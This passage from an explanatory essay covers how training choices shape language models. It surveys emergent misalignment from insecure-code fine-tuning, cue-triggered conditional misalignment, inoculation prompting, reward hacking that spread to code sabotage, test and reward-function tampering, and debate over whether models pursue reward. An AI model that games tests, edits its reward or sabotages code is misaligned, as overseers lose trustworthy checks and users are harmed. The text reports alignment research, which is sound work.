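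Unlike deliberate sabotage, choices about training length and model size arise in practice, and they also made a difference. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and larger models beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss by up to 6.9 points.

Liu and colleagues connect these differences to the flatness of the minimum, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measured it by adding up the curvature of the loss over all the weights. On a third grammatical category, the ordinary model had a total curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the sabotaged one.

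They also prove that training drifts towards flatter minima after it reaches the lowest loss. The weights can still move then because text is unpredictable. In the zookeeper corpus, the best model gives "panda" a probability p of 0.5 after "The zookeeper fed the". Each sentence with "panda" pushes that word's score up with a slope of 0.5, and each sentence with "lion" pushes it down by the same amount. The pushes average zero, but their variance is 0.25. The curvature of the loss with respect to that score, p(1 − p), is also 0.25. This equality holds in general for a model that matches the true probabilities, so the noise is strongest where the loss curves most. The proof assumes very small steps and a smooth, connected set of minima. Under these assumptions, the noise gradually moves the weights towards minima with less total curvature.

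### Tests on larger models

Models trained on real text never reach the minimum loss, so later studies compare models whose losses are only close. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training computes the gradients of several batches at the same weights and adds them up. Nexus instead takes a small step after each batch on a copy of the model, then uses the copy's total change in weights as the update. This favours weights at which the gradients from different kinds of text point in similar directions.

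At 3 billion parameters, the pretraining loss was 1.606 with ordinary training and 1.602 with Nexus. Nexus raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44% to 59%, by far the largest gain on any test. The average over eight tests rose from 37.1% to 40.3%, though accuracy on one set of science questions fell by 3.2 points. Nexus in effect adds a term to the objective, so the two models reached nearly the same pretraining loss under slightly different objectives.

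In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied only the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, during pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning tasks. The table compares the tested settings that did best by each standard.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
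| Llama-2, 0.5 and 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Choosing the setting with the lowest pretraining loss would usually have produced a worse final model. This was not true of the largest model, so the effect may matter less at commercial sizes.

The evidence that flatness is the cause is weaker. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared pairs of fine-tuned models with nearly the same loss, and the flatter one scored higher on the task in 57% to 77% of pairs. When models were trained for different lengths of time, however, the flatter ones did better on general instructions but worse on the task. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that a short phase of training for flatness made a 1-billion-parameter model forget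 less during later training on three datasets, but not on a fourth, a music dataset.

### Insecure code and conduct elsewhere

Fine-tuning leaves much more undetermined than pretraining, because its examples cover far fewer situations. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The loss covered only the code. Yet in conversations unrelated to programming, the model also began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

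The rate of this behaviour depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how far the behaviour had spread.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the unrequested insecure code had the strongest effect on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

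The target tokens were identical in the two insecure datasets, so the code alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Betley and colleagues suggested that the class request gives an innocent reason for writing insecure code. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose malicious programmers leave a security flaw in half of their answers and helpful ones in 0.5%. One flawed answer then multiplies the odds that its author is malicious by 100. If the user has asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer supply it equally often, and the odds stay the same. A network doesn't carry out this calculation, but its pretraining text contains the same associations. Making a malicious author more probable in every context is one way to lower the loss on thousands of flawed answers. The change then affects other conversations because they use the same weights, much as the goblins spread beyond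 the Nerdy personality.

### Which models become misaligned?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They measured behavior with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. GPT-4o was 13.4 percentage points more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

Of twelve openly available models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned in both training runs. They were among the largest models in the study. Three others, including Llama-3.1-70B, became significantly misaligned in only one run, although both runs used the same data and starting model. The subject of the training data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which training on insecure code did not make Qwen3-32B significantly misaligned, but training on bad medical advice made about 42% of its answers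 misaligned.

Misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps, but its behaviour did not yet differ significantly from that of the model trained on secure code. Across the seven runs with misalignment, models had learned 93% of the task on average at the last point where there was no significant difference. Further training added little skill and made their behaviour worse, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that further training improved a model after its loss had levelled off.

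Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. That is sound advice, but a test that finds no significant difference may miss rare bad answers, and avoiding the problem in one run would have meant stopping with only 75% of the skill.

### Learning to cheat on a reward

Emergent misalignment also occurs in reward training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment using programming tasks from the company's own model training. A model that learned to earn the reward without solving the tasks properly also cooperated with malicious requests and tried to sabotage code, although training had rewarded neither behavior.

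The company then gave the model ordinary safety training on conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then behaved well in conversations like those in its safety training but was misaligned in some other settings.

A faulty reward can therefore do harm beyond the task it is used to train. The earlier experiments with a verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" measured the damage to arithmetic but did not test whether the model's behavior had changed elsewhere. A developer who checks only the trained task would miss any such change.

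### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

The class requests suggest a remedy called inoculation prompting, which two groups published independently in October 2025. The developer keeps the training answers, adds to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. If every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English once the instruction was removed, but often still in capitals. If the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model often still answered in Spanish, but without the capitals. They used the same method against emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious,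 evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. Misaligned answers became very rare, though the models still wrote insecure code.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model only on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only for that test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than when they didn't. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than it had before training.

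### Why would this work?

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising and so leaves less for training to change. This follows from the gradient, which is the predicted probability minus the target. Suppose an unprompted model gives the first token of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01. The gradient for that token has a magnitude of 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the magnitude falls to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make the capitals less surprising, so training still pushes the model towards them.

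Several results fit this account. A prompt about writing code failed to prevent misalignment when it did not mention the flaws in the code, but a similar prompt that described them succeeded. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The same method worked less well with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests.

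Their base model is an exception. The instructions worked on it even though none of them had made it cheat before training, so they cannot have made the cheating much less surprising. The model may have learned to cheat only when the instruction was present, which can also lower the training loss because the instruction appears in every example. In that case, something like the instruction should bring the cheating back. A reminder should have little effect if there was little to learn, because the model should hardly have changed.

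### Reminders that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues tested models with such reminders. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the usual questions with and without a cue from training. In the first two rows, the cue was a request to format the answer as Python code, and in the third it was a remark about preparing class materials.

| Training | Usual questions | With a cue |
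|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The original control was therefore less clean than it had seemed, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed only 0.3% misalignment after the same training and with the same cue. The first two rows also suggest the order of the data matters, since chat examples removed far more of the misalignment when they came after the insecure code than when the researchers mixed the two. The proportions also differed, so order may not be the only cause.

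Inoculation similarly left behaviour that certain prompts could bring back. In one test, GPT-4.1 trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training data. Models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never made this claim without a prompt, but nearly always made it when the prompt included that sentence. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the claim. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only sentences very close to it brought the behaviour back.

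These results support the second explanation but don't rule out the first. The prompt could both reduce how much the model changes and tie the remaining change to a cue. In one experiment, a model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on a model's own answers is closer to reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses inoculation during reinforcement learning, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the misalignment that came from cheating.

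Other limits are more practical. Wichers and colleagues told a model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and found that the instruction was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in that work, inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a user explicitly asked. In its own experiments, the paper found no consistent difference between models trained on unrequested insecure code and models trained on code requested for a class. The protection a request gives therefore varies between models and tests.

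### Does a trained model want its reward?

People who worry about advanced AI have long disputed what goals reward training would give a capable system. One fear is that it would pursue the reward itself and seize control of the reward signal if it could. Alex Turner argued against this expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward optimiser trained to eat pizza would skip the pizza and take the reward.

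Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, in which the reward is a number that determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever produced an answer. Suppose one model solves a problem because it pursues correct answers and another because it pursues reward. If they write the same answer, they get the same reward, which favours neither motive. As with the word and the stars in the film reviews, training cannot separate the two motives while they lead to the same answers.

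Experiments show that when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, an agent can learn the wrong one, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored it. Shah and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the expert was replaced by a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost points.

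The rewards in these experiments were correct, so more accurate grading would not have helped. Nor did the agents become reward optimisers, since they gave up reward to continue a habit. But they were small networks with no concept of reward. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and AI systems that pursue them before its reward training begins, so if a motive to pursue reward already influences some of its answers, reward training could reinforce it. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to result from ordinary training.

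Critics reply that strong training selects for whatever earns the most reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's claim doesn't cover some of these, such as programs that search ahead for the moves with the highest expected reward.

The selection argument is strongest where a model can earn reward without doing the task. Suppose a model solves 80% of its programming tasks honestly and could pass the tests in a tenth of all tasks by tampering with them. A model that tampers whenever it can earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 instead of 0.80. With β = 0.01, the optimum multiplies the odds of that strategy by e², or about 7. Selection therefore favours tampering, but it doesn't determine whether the model wants reward or just has a habit of editing tests,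 because both kinds of model earn 0.82.

Recent evidence fits this distinction. Models often find unintended ways to pass tests, which many people describe as pursuing reward. A model changing the reward itself would be more direct evidence that it pursues reward, but this appears to be rare. When Anthropic gradually led a version of Claude towards tasks in which it could edit its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

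The work on inoculation supports Turner on a narrower point, that the reward alone cannot determine what a model comes to pursue. The inoculation instruction does not change the training answers or, in reward training, the scores, but it does change how a model behaves elsewhere. A simple desire for reward also does not explain why the cheating model at Anthropic went on to sabotage code when no reward depended on it. A broader change in character, like the one that follows training on insecure code, explains this better.

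None of this rules out reward optimisation in a more capable model. If a model writes "this will get a higher reward" in its reasoning, it may be pursuing reward, or the phrase may just mean doing the task well. A clearer test would offer the model the choice in Turner's definition, between reward without the task and the task without reward, in many settings unlike those in training.
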